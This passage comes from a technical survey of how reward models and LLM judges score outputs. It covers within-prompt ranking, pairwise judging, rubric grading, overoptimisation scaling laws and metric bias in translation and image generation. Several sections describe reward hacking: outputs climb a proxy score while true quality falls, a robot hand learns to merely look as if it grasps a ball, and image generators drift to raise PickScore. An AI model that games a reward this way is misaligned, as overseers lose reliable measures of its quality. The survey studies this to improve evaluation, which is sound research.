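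The analysis splits each score into the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average:

$$S_{x,i} = \mu^S_x + \varepsilon^S_{x,i} \qquad O_{x,i} = \mu^O_x + \varepsilon^O_{x,i}$$

Here $S$ is the judge's score for answer $i$ to prompt $x$, and $O$ is the reference score. Best-of-N selection depends only on the deviations from the prompt average, because all the candidates share that average. The overall correlation was 0.47, but the correlation between the deviations was only 0.27. When the reference score put an answer 10 points above its prompt's average, GPT-5 scored it only 1.8 points higher on average.

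The overall correlation can look respectable because most of the variation lay between prompts: 74% for the judge and 81% for the reference. The two parts combine as

$$r = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81} + r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19}$$

With $r_{\text{within}} = 0.27$, the second term contributes only about 0.06 of the total 0.47, so a judge that ordered each prompt's answers at random would still have had an overall correlation of about 0.41. GPT-5's scores were a passable guide to which prompts had good answers but a weak guide to which answer to keep, which is the opposite of the weakness that preference training leaves in a reward model.

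### How much of the possible gain a judge captures

The practical cost of weak ranking depends on how much the candidates differ. Landesberg measures it with the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of the best answers} - \text{quality of random picks}}$$

Each quantity is an average over prompts. Choosing at random scores 0% and choosing perfectly scores 100%. If four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random pick averages about 0.74, so choosing the second-best answer does worse than picking at random.

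GPT-5's best-of-4 choices recovered 21.0% of the possible gain. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick. If scores and quality are both normally distributed and there are no ties, the expected recovery equals the within-prompt correlation for any number of candidates. Recovery would then be 27%, 6 points higher than observed.

Ties account for some of the loss. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied, compared with 16% in the reference. Having only 20 levels does little harm in itself, since rounding continuous scores to 20 levels in Landesberg's simulation lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. It seems more likely that the ties did harm because GPT-5 gave most of the answers the same few scores. Averaging five scores per answer on 500 of the prompts cut ties for first place from 99%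 of prompts to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

Correcting the level of the scores can't fix their order. Landesberg recalibrated five judges by mapping each score to the reference score it usually goes with, using curves that always rise. The overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points.

The five judges also varied a great deal on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

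| Prompted judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Weak ranking is therefore not inherent to prompted judges. Scores also depend on which answers are included in the test. Each prompt had a fifth, deliberately unhelpful answer, which the main test left out. Including it raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the other four answers.

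### Asking the judge to compare

GPT-5 may give two answers the same score yet pick the better one when it compares them directly. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs. When GPT-5 scored each answer alone (pointwise judging), it tied 59.8% of pairs and recovered 21.1% of the gain available from picking the better of two. When it compared both answers (pairwise judging), it tied 3.9% and recovered 61.2%. Both recovery figures were raised by 500 easy pairs that included a deliberately unhelpful answer.

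The most informative pairs are the 3,662 in which GPT-5 gave both outputs the same score but the reference ranked one higher. When GPT-5 compared the two outputs directly, it chose one in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 66% for the smallest quality gaps to 94% for the largest, so GPT-5 could detect differences that its scores did not show.

However, the gain didn't carry over reliably to four candidates. Combining the available comparisons on 3,741 prompts raised best-of-4 recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of these prompts had all six possible comparisons. In a smaller test that used all six, pairwise judging did worse than pointwise. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% on 100 prompts, and GPT-5's fell from 79.8% to 68.6% on 40. Pairwise judging also used more than twice as many tokens.

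These samples are small, and GPT-5's pointwise recovery on them, 79.8%, is nearly four times its recovery on the 5,000 prompts. The two tests must differ in more than the format of the judgment, so the small one doesn't cleanly refute the large one. Landesberg concludes that developers should test a judge on the number and kind of candidates they will use. The work covers only fixed judges choosing among fixed answers, not training.

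A pairwise judge can also pick a clear winner but change its verdict when the same comparison is repeated. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated the same comparisons 50 times with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each of the 29 tasks had two good answers chosen to be close in quality. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own most common verdict on that task. The figure reached 56% on one reasoning task; it could exceed 50% because the judge could also declare a tie. A majority vote needed 11 runs, on average, to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time.

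The same judges also scored each answer on its own 50 times. The average gap between the two answers' mean scores was only 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan sees this as a sign that forcing a choice can produce a winner even when the preference is weak or non-existent. Some of the instability may come from the order of the answers, which changed at random between runs. GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer presented first on 21 of the 29 tasks.

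Small score gaps don't prove that the answers were equally good, though. The average scores were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room at the top of the scale to separate them. Landesberg's reference labels showed that equal scores can hide real differences. Yagubyan had no such labels, so the experiment can't show whether a preference was invented or reflected a real difference that the scores missed.

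### Recovering a finer score from a single answer

Pairwise judging isn't the only way round crowded scores. Licht and colleagues found the same crowding when they asked language models to rate political texts from 1 to 9. Llama-3.3-70B gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8. But before a language model writes a number, it assigns a probability to each possible one. The team averaged the numbers using those probabilities as weights:

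$$s = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{9} k\,P(k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{9} P(k)}$$

Suppose a model gives one text a 90% chance of a 6 and a 10% chance of a 7, and another text a 60% chance of a 6 and a 40% chance of a 7. Its most likely score is 6 for both, but the averages weighted by probability are 6.1 and 6.4.

Without the weighting, pairwise comparisons produced better measurements than direct scores. With it, and with five worked examples in the prompt, pointwise scoring ranked the texts as well as pairwise comparison or better. For the largest Qwen model, the rank correlations with human-based scores were:

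| What the score measured | Pointwise, weighted | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Negativity of campaign advertisements | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Grandstanding in Congress | 0.66 | 0.56 |

The distances between scores were less accurate. The pointwise scores had larger average errors than the pairwise ones on the first dataset (0.20 against 0.16) and the third (0.29 against 0.19). This comparison may favour pairwise judging, because the reference scores also came from fitting a Bradley-Terry model to comparisons. Weighting helps less when a model is nearly certain of one number, as Llama-3.3-70B often was. It is also harder to do with closed models, because the companies that sell access to them often hide most of the probabilities.

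Licht and colleagues then trained small reward models on human comparisons. With 2,000 pairs, a model built on DeBERTa-v3-large, which is far smaller than the prompted models, ranked texts better than the best prompted model on two of the three datasets. Its scores were comparable across all the texts in a dataset because the human comparisons, unlike ordinary preference data for chatbots, linked all the texts, directly or through other texts.

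The two pointwise-versus-pairwise results are compatible. Landesberg compared pairwise judging with single-number scores, which cluster together, while Licht and colleagues compared it with weighted averages, which cluster less. The tasks also differ. Rating how negative an advertisement is requires judging only one defined quality, while choosing the more helpful of two similar chatbot answers requires weighing several.

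### The same split for fitted reward models

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski applied a similar decomposition to fitted reward models, including three that learned only from preference pairs. They measured the rank correlation between scores and human helpfulness ratings. Then they subtracted from each score and each rating the average for the other responses to the same prompt, and measured the correlation again:

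| Pair-trained reward model | HelpSteer, overall | HelpSteer, within prompts | HelpSteer2, overall | HelpSteer2, within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.47 |

On HelpSteer2, the correlation rises when measured within prompts, whereas GPT-5's fell. This is what we would expect if training taught the model to rank answers to the same prompt but did not constrain the offset added to each prompt's scores.

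However, three other reward models, which learned from ratings, showed the same rise on HelpSteer2, so the way reward models learn isn't the whole explanation. People's ratings in that dataset hardly differ from prompt to prompt, so the large differences between prompts in the models' scores can only lower the overall correlation. In Landesberg's data, 81% of the variation in the reference lay between prompts, so a judge got credit for detecting it. HelpSteer2's annotators also saw both responses to a prompt while rating them, which may have made the ratings more like comparisons. In HelpSteer, where annotators rated responses independently, the two correlations are about equal.

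Two recent prompted judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, similarly gave scores that varied more between prompts than human ratings did. On HelpSteer2, about half of the variation in their scores was between prompts, compared with roughly none for the human ratings. Even with ten ratings averaged for each response, the two judges gave both responses the same score in 36% and 27% of same-prompt pairs on HelpSteer. When the scores differed, they matched the human order about three-quarters of the time.

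Some of the difference in average scores between prompts looks like an offset unrelated to quality. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts into shorter and longer halves, all 17 scorers they tested gave lower average scores to responses in the longer half, though human ratings barely differed. But differences between prompts can also contain information about quality. On HelpSteer, the average score for a prompt had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.58 with its average human rating. Replacing every prompt with the same generic instruction reduced the correlation to between −0.03 and 0.15, so the useful information came from scoring each response together with its own prompt.

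Better ranking within prompts didn't guarantee better selection across them either. On HelpSteer2, removing the prompt-level part of the score reduced the share of selected responses that were the worse of their pair from 21–27% to 10–18% across the six main models. But the average rating of the selected responses fell for every model, by 0.01 to 0.24 points. A response that is only fair can score far above the other in its pair if the other is terrible.

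The overall scale of each model's scores is also ambiguous, though it doesn't affect any of these correlations. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) measured how much reward models' scores changed with the occupations mentioned in a text. The average difference was about 27 points for one model and 0.002 for another. Those figures don't establish that the first model was more biased, because each model has its own arbitrary unit.

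### Single outputs and whole systems

Researchers who evaluate machine translation distinguish two levels of agreement. Segment-level agreement measures whether a score matches human judgments of individual translations, usually of a sentence or short passage. System-level agreement measures whether ranking systems by their average score over many segments gives the same order as people's ranking. The same distinction applies to chatbot answers and pictures.

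A score can be very noisy on single outputs and still have good system-level agreement. Suppose the quality of each system's outputs has a standard deviation of 1, system B is better than system A by 0.2 on average, and independent random errors reduce the score's correlation with quality to 0.27. On a single prompt, B's output scores higher only about 51.5% of the time. But the errors average out over many prompts, and over 5,000 prompts B has the higher average score with a probability above 99%.

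A score with good segment-level agreement can also rank systems wrongly. Suppose another score measures quality perfectly, except that it adds 0.3 to every output from system A because of its formatting. Over equal numbers of outputs from systems A and B, this score has a correlation of 0.99 with quality. Yet it puts A's average 0.1 above B's when A's true average is 0.2 below, and adding more prompts only makes the wrong result more certain. Landesberg states as a theorem that accurate averages and accurate within-prompt rankings are independent properties.

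Real reward models can differ in this way. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's tests, ArmoRM and Tulu-3-8B-RM each ordered 73% of HelpSteer2 pairs as people did. The researchers also used each reward model to rank five language models and compared the rankings with one from a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge. After they removed the prompt-level part of the scores, Tulu-3-8B-RM almost always agreed with the judge about which of two language models was better, while ArmoRM agreed about 70% of the time. This is an illustration rather than a precise measurement, because the test covered only five language models and used an AI judge as the reference. It fits the earlier results, in which the Aesthetic scorer ranked picture generators well despite many errors on single pictures.

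### Specialised metrics and general judges

Machine translation researchers have been building automatic scores for much longer than chatbot developers have. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that the two fields do much the same work but rarely cite each other. Two small experiments tested what each field might be missing. Gehrmann still wants some separation between scores used for training and those used for evaluation.

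In one, Gehrmann tried an old translation metric on a recent reward-model benchmark. The task was to pick the better of two translations that human raters had scored similarly. CometKiwi, a metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, competed with the two best general models on the benchmark:

| Translation direction | CometKiwi | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 59% | 71% | 62% |
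| English to German | 68% | 61% | 69% |
| Chinese to English | 59% | 77% | 76% |
| English to Chinese | 86% | 80% | 79% |

CometKiwi won clearly on translations into Chinese and nearly matched the best model on translations into German, but lost on translations into English. The benchmark paper had suggested that hard translation pairs called for more sophisticated methods. CometKiwi's success supports only the limited claim that, for some languages, a small existing metric already did better than the large models tested in that paper.

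In the other experiment, Gehrmann did the reverse and had general language models judge whether an article supports the claims in its summary, a task for which researchers had already built a metric. The test used 7,793 summaries from SEAHORSE, a multilingual collection of human judgments. The prompted models' answers correlated with the human labels at 0.42 to 0.50, while a dedicated metric trained on SEAHORSE reached 0.59. Even two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, scored lower than the dedicated metric.

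The dedicated metric had an advantage because it could learn these annotators' habits as well as the task. Gehrmann mentions quirks in the annotations as one possible explanation and notes that other studies have found the opposite result. The two reasoning models also agreed with each other on 89% of summaries, compared with 73% agreement between human raters. Two judges can therefore agree often even when both differ from the human labels in the same way.

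### Marking with a rubric

A rubric gives a judge written criteria for each mark, so the score has a stated meaning, but the judge may not apply the criteria as an expert would. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 224 expert-marked answers by high-school students to 14 mathematics problems. Four leading models received the problem, a reference solution with a step-by-step marking scheme, and the student's answer. They had to analyse the answer before giving a mark.

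| Prompted judge | Exact match, student answers | Off by two marks or more, student answers | Exact match, AI-written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 37.4% |

When a second person marked 50 of the student answers, 82% of the marks matched the expert's exactly and none differed by two or more. Ambiguity in the marking scheme therefore can't explain most of the judges' errors. Mao and colleagues examined the 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was off by two marks or more. The most common problem, in 41% of them, was misjudging how heavily to penalise an error, and Gemini often gave partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 31%, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic.

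These are failures of absolute grading, and they don't show how well the judges ranked the students. The judges did better on AI-written answers to the same 14 problems, marked by the same experts, so a developer who checked a judge only on those answers would overestimate its accuracy on students' work.

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, reached a more favourable conclusion about rubrics, but measured how much marks depended on the judge. Six configurations of two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations and marked one another's answers. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in marks, and differences between judges only 0.2%. This is evidence that the judges were interchangeable, but the study had no human marks against which to check their accuracy.

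Lin included two answer sheets with known values. A blank sheet got zero in all 432 gradings, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks. The judges therefore graded correctly at both ends of the scale, but examiners mostly disagree about partly correct answers.

To find out which part of the rubric mattered, Lin removed pieces of it for 12 of the questions. Reliability, where 1 means the judges are interchangeable, was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 without the detailed criteria, when the judges still had the official answer. Removing the official answer too lowered reliability to 0.628 and raised the average mark by 7.4 percentage points.

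Reliability figures of this kind have the same weakness as an overall correlation, because they depend on how much the answers differ. On six mostly free-form writing questions whose examiners had published no marking scheme, reliability was only 0.466. The judges disagreed by about as many marks there as on questions with detailed schemes, but they gave nearly every answer a similar mark, so their disagreement was large compared with the differences between answers.

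## Grading a model with the score it was trained on

Suppose a reward model's scores meant the same thing on every prompt, each one-point difference reflected the same difference in quality, and its errors were random, averaging zero for every output. Its scores would still be too high, on average, for the outputs it had helped to select.

### Why the winner's score is too high

If 16 answers to one prompt are all truly worth 6 out of 10, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the scores will average about 6. The highest score will average 7.8, because the largest of 16 such errors is usually well above zero. Best-of-16 selection returns the answer with the highest score, so a developer who reports that score as the answer's grade will overstate its quality by an average of 1.8 points.

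When the answers differ in quality, selection finds better answers as well as luckier ones. In the table, quality and error each follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and zero is the quality of an average answer:

| Candidates | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
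| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Generating more candidates keeps improving the winner, but the score exaggerates its quality by more each time. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for independent, normally distributed quality and error:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score} = s] = m + (s - m)\,\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

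Here $m$ is the average quality, and the errors average zero. When the variances of quality and error are equal, the fraction is one half, so a winner that scores 2.50 has a quality of 1.25 on average.

A developer who knew both variances could therefore correct the grade. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove a more general version in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If each score is the best estimate of the true reward that the comparison data allows, then the average score of the selected outputs equals their average true reward. Real reward models aren't guaranteed to meet this condition. A developer can measure a reward model's errors on ordinary outputs, but heavy selection and training produce unusual outputs, on which the errors may be much larger.

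### How proxy and true reward part

Gao and colleagues found that the winner's true quality can fall in practice, although it never does in the table. Measuring quality with people would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work instead and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on comparisons that the gold model had labelled, and raised the proxy score with either best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning.

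Before comparing the two scores, the researchers shifted every reward model so that the starting system's average score was zero, and rescaled the proxies to fit the gold model's preferences. The proxy score kept rising while the gold reward rose, levelled off and then fell. Because of the adjustments, a wrong overall zero point or unit can't explain this difference.

Simple formulas fit the gold reward well. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the system has moved from its starting point. For best-of-N selection the divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 1.8 for 16 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. The gain in gold reward is

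$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. The best-of-N gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. At twice that distance it is back to zero, and the selected outputs are no better than random ones, despite their much higher proxy scores. The team settled on this formula using up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it on up to 60,000, so it passed a real prediction test.

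Gao and colleagues attribute part of the gap to selecting random errors, as in the table, but think the eventual fall in gold reward comes mostly from outputs unlike those the proxy learned from. For instance, a proxy that has learned to reward length may keep doing so long after extra length has stopped helping. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. A penalty for drifting from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping early. It didn't measurably raise the gold reward at a given distance from that model, though the team warned that this could depend on the training settings.

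Aouad and colleagues cite later experiments by Rafailov and others in which the same rise and fall appeared with DPO-style methods. They also cite work on combining several reward models, which reduces the problem without eliminating it.

Their own contribution concerns the amount of data, for which the 2022 study had found no clean rule. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as

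$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Moving further from the starting model helps only until $K$ reaches about $\log M$. After that, the comparisons don't contain enough information to support a larger gain, however high the proxy score goes. Data is a slow remedy, too. Ignoring constants, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%.

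They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The best gold reward each proxy could reach closely followed the square root of $\log M$. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth. Neither study used human judges to measure the true reward, and the 2026 study only selected or reweighted existing responses rather than training a system.

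### Translations chosen by a metric

Machine translation offers a test with human judges. A common technique there, called minimum Bayes risk decoding, generates many translations of a sentence and uses a metric to compare each one with all the others. The system then outputs the translation with the best average. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, did this with 128 translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro. They compared the results with greedy decoding, in which the model simply writes the most probable next piece of text at each step. MetricX and the two COMET metrics below are neural networks trained on human ratings, while chrF counts overlapping strings of characters:

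| How the system chose its translation | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 57.2 |
| Selected with MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 50.3 |
| Selected with XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 50.4 |
| Selected with chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 77.6 | 58.6 |

On each metric, the translations selected with that metric scored best. Translations selected with one neural metric also scored well on the others, so a researcher who selected with MetricX and evaluated with XCOMET-XXL would have reported a clear improvement.

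Human raters marked errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs, and translations selected with a single metric generally did not beat those from greedy decoding. In four combinations of metric and language pair, the raters found the selected translations significantly worse, although other neural metrics had scored them significantly better. For a Chinese passage in which a seller says that an order hasn't shipped yet, both MetricX and XCOMET-XXL selected a fluent translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. Earlier human evaluations had found gains from selection by metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that it used to help by making translations more fluent, and that this advantage has shrunk now that language models already write fluently. Only one person rated each translation in the new evaluation, so the individual comparisons are fairly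 noisy.

Selecting by average rank across several metrics, as Shen and colleagues did with image scorers, did beat greedy decoding in the human evaluation. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes another approach, a round-robin vote that compares candidates with one another, and reports that it correlated much better with human judgments than standard selection by metric did.

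The bias has affected public rankings. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) describes how Tower-v2, a system that used the metric COMET to choose its outputs, came first in all 11 language pairs at WMT 2024 according to the automatic metrics, but not in the human evaluation. The organisers' automatic ranking used MetricX and a relative of COMET, rather than COMET itself.

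Using a metric earlier in development seems to distort evaluation less. When Pombal and colleagues used metrics only to choose 80,000 training examples for a translation model, each metric still favoured the model trained on its own choices. But most of the other metrics, including chrF in two cases out of three, also scored the resulting models above one trained on random examples. The researchers no longer used the metric to choose the outputs they tested, so its errors affected the results less directly.

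### What image rewards produce

With pictures, a person can often see what the reward missed. In experiments by Hong and colleagues, training on HPSv2 led to oversaturated colours, as in the inpainting study, while rewarding the model for including the right objects led to plain scenes with the objects in the middle. Every reward they tried, including HPSv2 combined with the object detector, also left distorted shapes.

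They then built a scorer for distortion by refining a vision-language model's instructions until it could tell distorted pictures from undistorted ones. It gave the undistorted picture the higher score in 161 of their 202 pairs. Adding it to HPSv2 during training raised the realism score on a separate benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58, but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. Once a developer trains on the new scorer, it too stops being an independent check for distortion.

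Some of this damage is hard to spot. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, argue that preference training can push an image generator away from the kinds of pictures it originally learned to make. The drift soon becomes obvious when the reward checks only whether the lettering in a picture is correct and ignores the rest. But with PickScore, which assesses the whole picture, the drift can raise the score while the picture still looks good enough that nobody notices. Han and colleagues call this drift a root cause of reward hacking, but their theorem shows only when a training step will cause drift, and they accept that leaving the original range can help a weak generator.

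*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* gives an unusually full picture of how a reward and its evaluators can disagree. The developers trained the image generator FLUX.2 on either PickScore or their own preference model, which had learned from votes on the Arena website. In both cases the reward kept climbing while quality levelled off and then declined. They got better results by adding checklists of what each picture should and shouldn't contain. The table shows how often two AI judges preferred the trained generator to the original:

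| Training reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena preference model alone | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| PickScore alone | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| Arena preference model with checklists | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| PickScore with checklists | 58.1% | 61.1% |

The checklists helped by both judges' scores, but which preference model is better to train on depends on the judge. A paper that used only one judge could have drawn either conclusion about the preference models, depending on which judge it chose. Each row is a single training run, which is another reason to be cautious about the smaller differences.

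The developers examined 205 failures of their best generator at that stage and found two recurring faults: unrequested, garbled text, and photographic pictures when the prompt asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration. They wrote detectors for both. Giving the generator extra reward for avoiding the faults produced a win rate of only 52.6%, with Gemini as the judge. Using the detectors only to cancel any credit a faulty picture had earned from the preference model produced 63.5%, because the generator could not earn reward from the detectors themselves.

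Gemini wasn't a fully independent judge in this evaluation. Versions of it filtered the training prompts, wrote the checklist questions and expanded the test prompts. The developers also used its verdicts to pick the best of five saved versions of each generator, then reported that version's result on the same 1,000 prompts. This is a small case of the selection problem. If the five versions were equally good and their errors independent, picking the winner would inflate its win rate by about 1.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4's verdicts avoid that particular inflation.

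The developers put the trained generators on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote without knowing which generator made which picture. The final version of FLUX.2 rated 69 points above the original, equivalent to winning about 60% of matchups between the two. These votes are much stronger evidence of improvement than a rising reward.

### When a held-out evaluator is independent

Leaving an evaluator out of training doesn't make its errors independent of the training score's errors. Suppose system A uses a reward model to select the best of 16 outputs, as in the first table, and reaches a true quality of 1.25. System B doesn't use the reward model and reaches 1.50. The reward model scores A at 2.50 and B at 1.50, so it ranks the worse system first.

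Now bring in a held-out evaluator whose errors are the same size. If its errors have a correlation of $\rho$ with the reward model's, it will score A's outputs at

$$1.25 + \rho \times 1.25$$

on average. With $\rho = 0.5$, A gets 1.87 and still beats B. The held-out evaluator ranks the systems correctly only if $\rho$ is below 0.2. As with any shared bias, testing on more prompts doesn't help.

The correlation that matters is between evaluators' errors. Two accurate evaluators will often agree simply because both score good work highly. Pombal and colleagues make this distinction and argue that translation metrics' errors are correlated, because most of the metrics have similar architectures and are trained on similar data. When they used the metric BLEURT to select translations, COMET's scores were distorted in the same direction as when they used COMET, though by less. Chatbot reward models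 built from the same language model may share errors for the same reason. Gao and colleagues cite correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer to human judgment.

An evaluator can also be independent but inaccurate. chrF, which measures character overlap, has little in common with a neural metric, but it is a crude measure of translation quality. Pombal and colleagues measured how well various metrics matched human rankings of Tower-v2 and three leading language models, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. chrF scored 0.46. COMET scored 0.68, even though it had been used to choose Tower-v2's outputs, and the other neural metrics scored about 0.65. Switching from COMET to a different metric would therefore have made this evaluation worse.

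Their alternative was to estimate the score COMET would have given if it had not been used to select the translation. They trained a small model to predict COMET's scores from those of several other metrics, using translations that no metric had selected, and applied it to Tower-v2. This reached 0.685, against 0.678 for COMET itself, so the correction helped very little on average. It did better with some other sets of metrics, but its inputs still contain any bias the metrics share.

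Even human evaluators, the obvious independent choice, can share a reward model's biases. The Arena preference model learned from votes by visitors to the same website that later ranked the finished generators. If those visitors overrate glossy pictures, both the reward and the final ranking will too. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. Another person watching the same video could easily be fooled, but a sensor on the ball would show that the hand wasn't holding it.

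A developer can test for shared errors by having people label some outputs from the trained system and checking whether the reward model and the evaluator overrate the same ones. Labels on older outputs are less useful, since training may have made rare errors common.

### Should the two kinds of score stay separate?

Gehrmann wants researchers who build reward models and those who build evaluation metrics to share methods, test each other's models and use better human data, but not to merge the two kinds of score. The argument rests on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. A model of human preferences may be accurate on typical outputs and wrong on rare ones, and optimisation pushes towards the rare ones. Gehrmann also fears a monoculture in which every developer optimises for the same few benchmarks, whereas several different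 targets would at least fail in different ways.

The case for keeping reward models and metrics separate is strong, but the proposal that they also share methods and human data works against that separation. Sharing would make both more accurate, but they would probably also make more of the same mistakes. The translation results show that using two similar networks under different names wouldn't provide much protection. The two need to make different errors, which may mean keeping some data, or some kinds of check, out of training.

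Researchers have often reported progress as a higher average reward. Liu and colleagues suspect that this practice explains some of the impressive results in research on aligning language models. They found that a commonly used reward model based on GPT-J ordered only 45% of pairs correctly on a test of harmlessness, and that its scores matched human evaluations poorly. The scores of a stronger model, Starling-34B, matched them reasonably well. Yet Liu and colleagues also reported their own training results as average rewards. A more accurate reward model makes this practice safer, but its errors still matter more once a system has been trained on its scores.

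The training reward is still worth reporting because it shows whether the optimisation worked. If the reward stays flat, the developer may have a bug, a learning rate that is too low or a reward with too little variance to learn from, and a disappointing result is weak evidence about whether the reward was worth pursuing. If the reward rises while independent evaluations stay flat or fall, the optimisation worked and the reward is the likely problem. Recording the reward also takes so little work that developers can do it at every step, while they can usually run human evaluations on only a few saved versions.

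Used this way, the training reward should be reported next to the held-out result, with both measured on the same prompts and at several points in training. Gao and colleagues could tell where their systems stopped improving only because they had plotted both.

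## Experiments that add an absolute reference point

If reward scores make poor grades because they lack a reference point, adding one should make them better grades. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this, each of which needs labels that ordinary preference data doesn't contain:

| Change | New labels it needs | Grading question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Let labellers reject every candidate | One more option in each comparison | Is this output good enough for its prompt? |
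| Compare outputs for different prompts | Comparisons between prompts | Is it better than an output for another prompt? |
| Train on ordered quality levels | A level, such as "bad" or "good", for each output | Both of the above |
| Calibrate finished scores | A labelled sample of outputs | Is system A better than system B, and by how much? |
| Compare with fixed reference outputs | A reference output for each prompt | Is system A better than system B? |

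Most published experiments use an easier test than the direct one, which would be to train an ordinary reward model and an anchored one on the same outputs, then count how often each accepts an output that people would reject.

### Letting labellers reject every candidate

In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) let a labeller choose one of two outputs or reject both. Economists call the option to reject both an outside option, as when a shopper comparing two phones can buy neither.

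The mathematics extends the Bradley-Terry model by giving rejection a value of its own. Let $R_i$ be the value of output $i$ minus the value of rejecting, so that rejection itself has a reward of zero. With the same Gumbel noise that produces the Bradley-Terry model,

$$P(\text{choose } i) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{R_j}} \qquad P(\text{reject all}) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{R_j}}$$

Dividing the first probability by the second and taking logarithms gives

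$$R_i = \log \frac{P(\text{choose } i)}{P(\text{reject all})}$$

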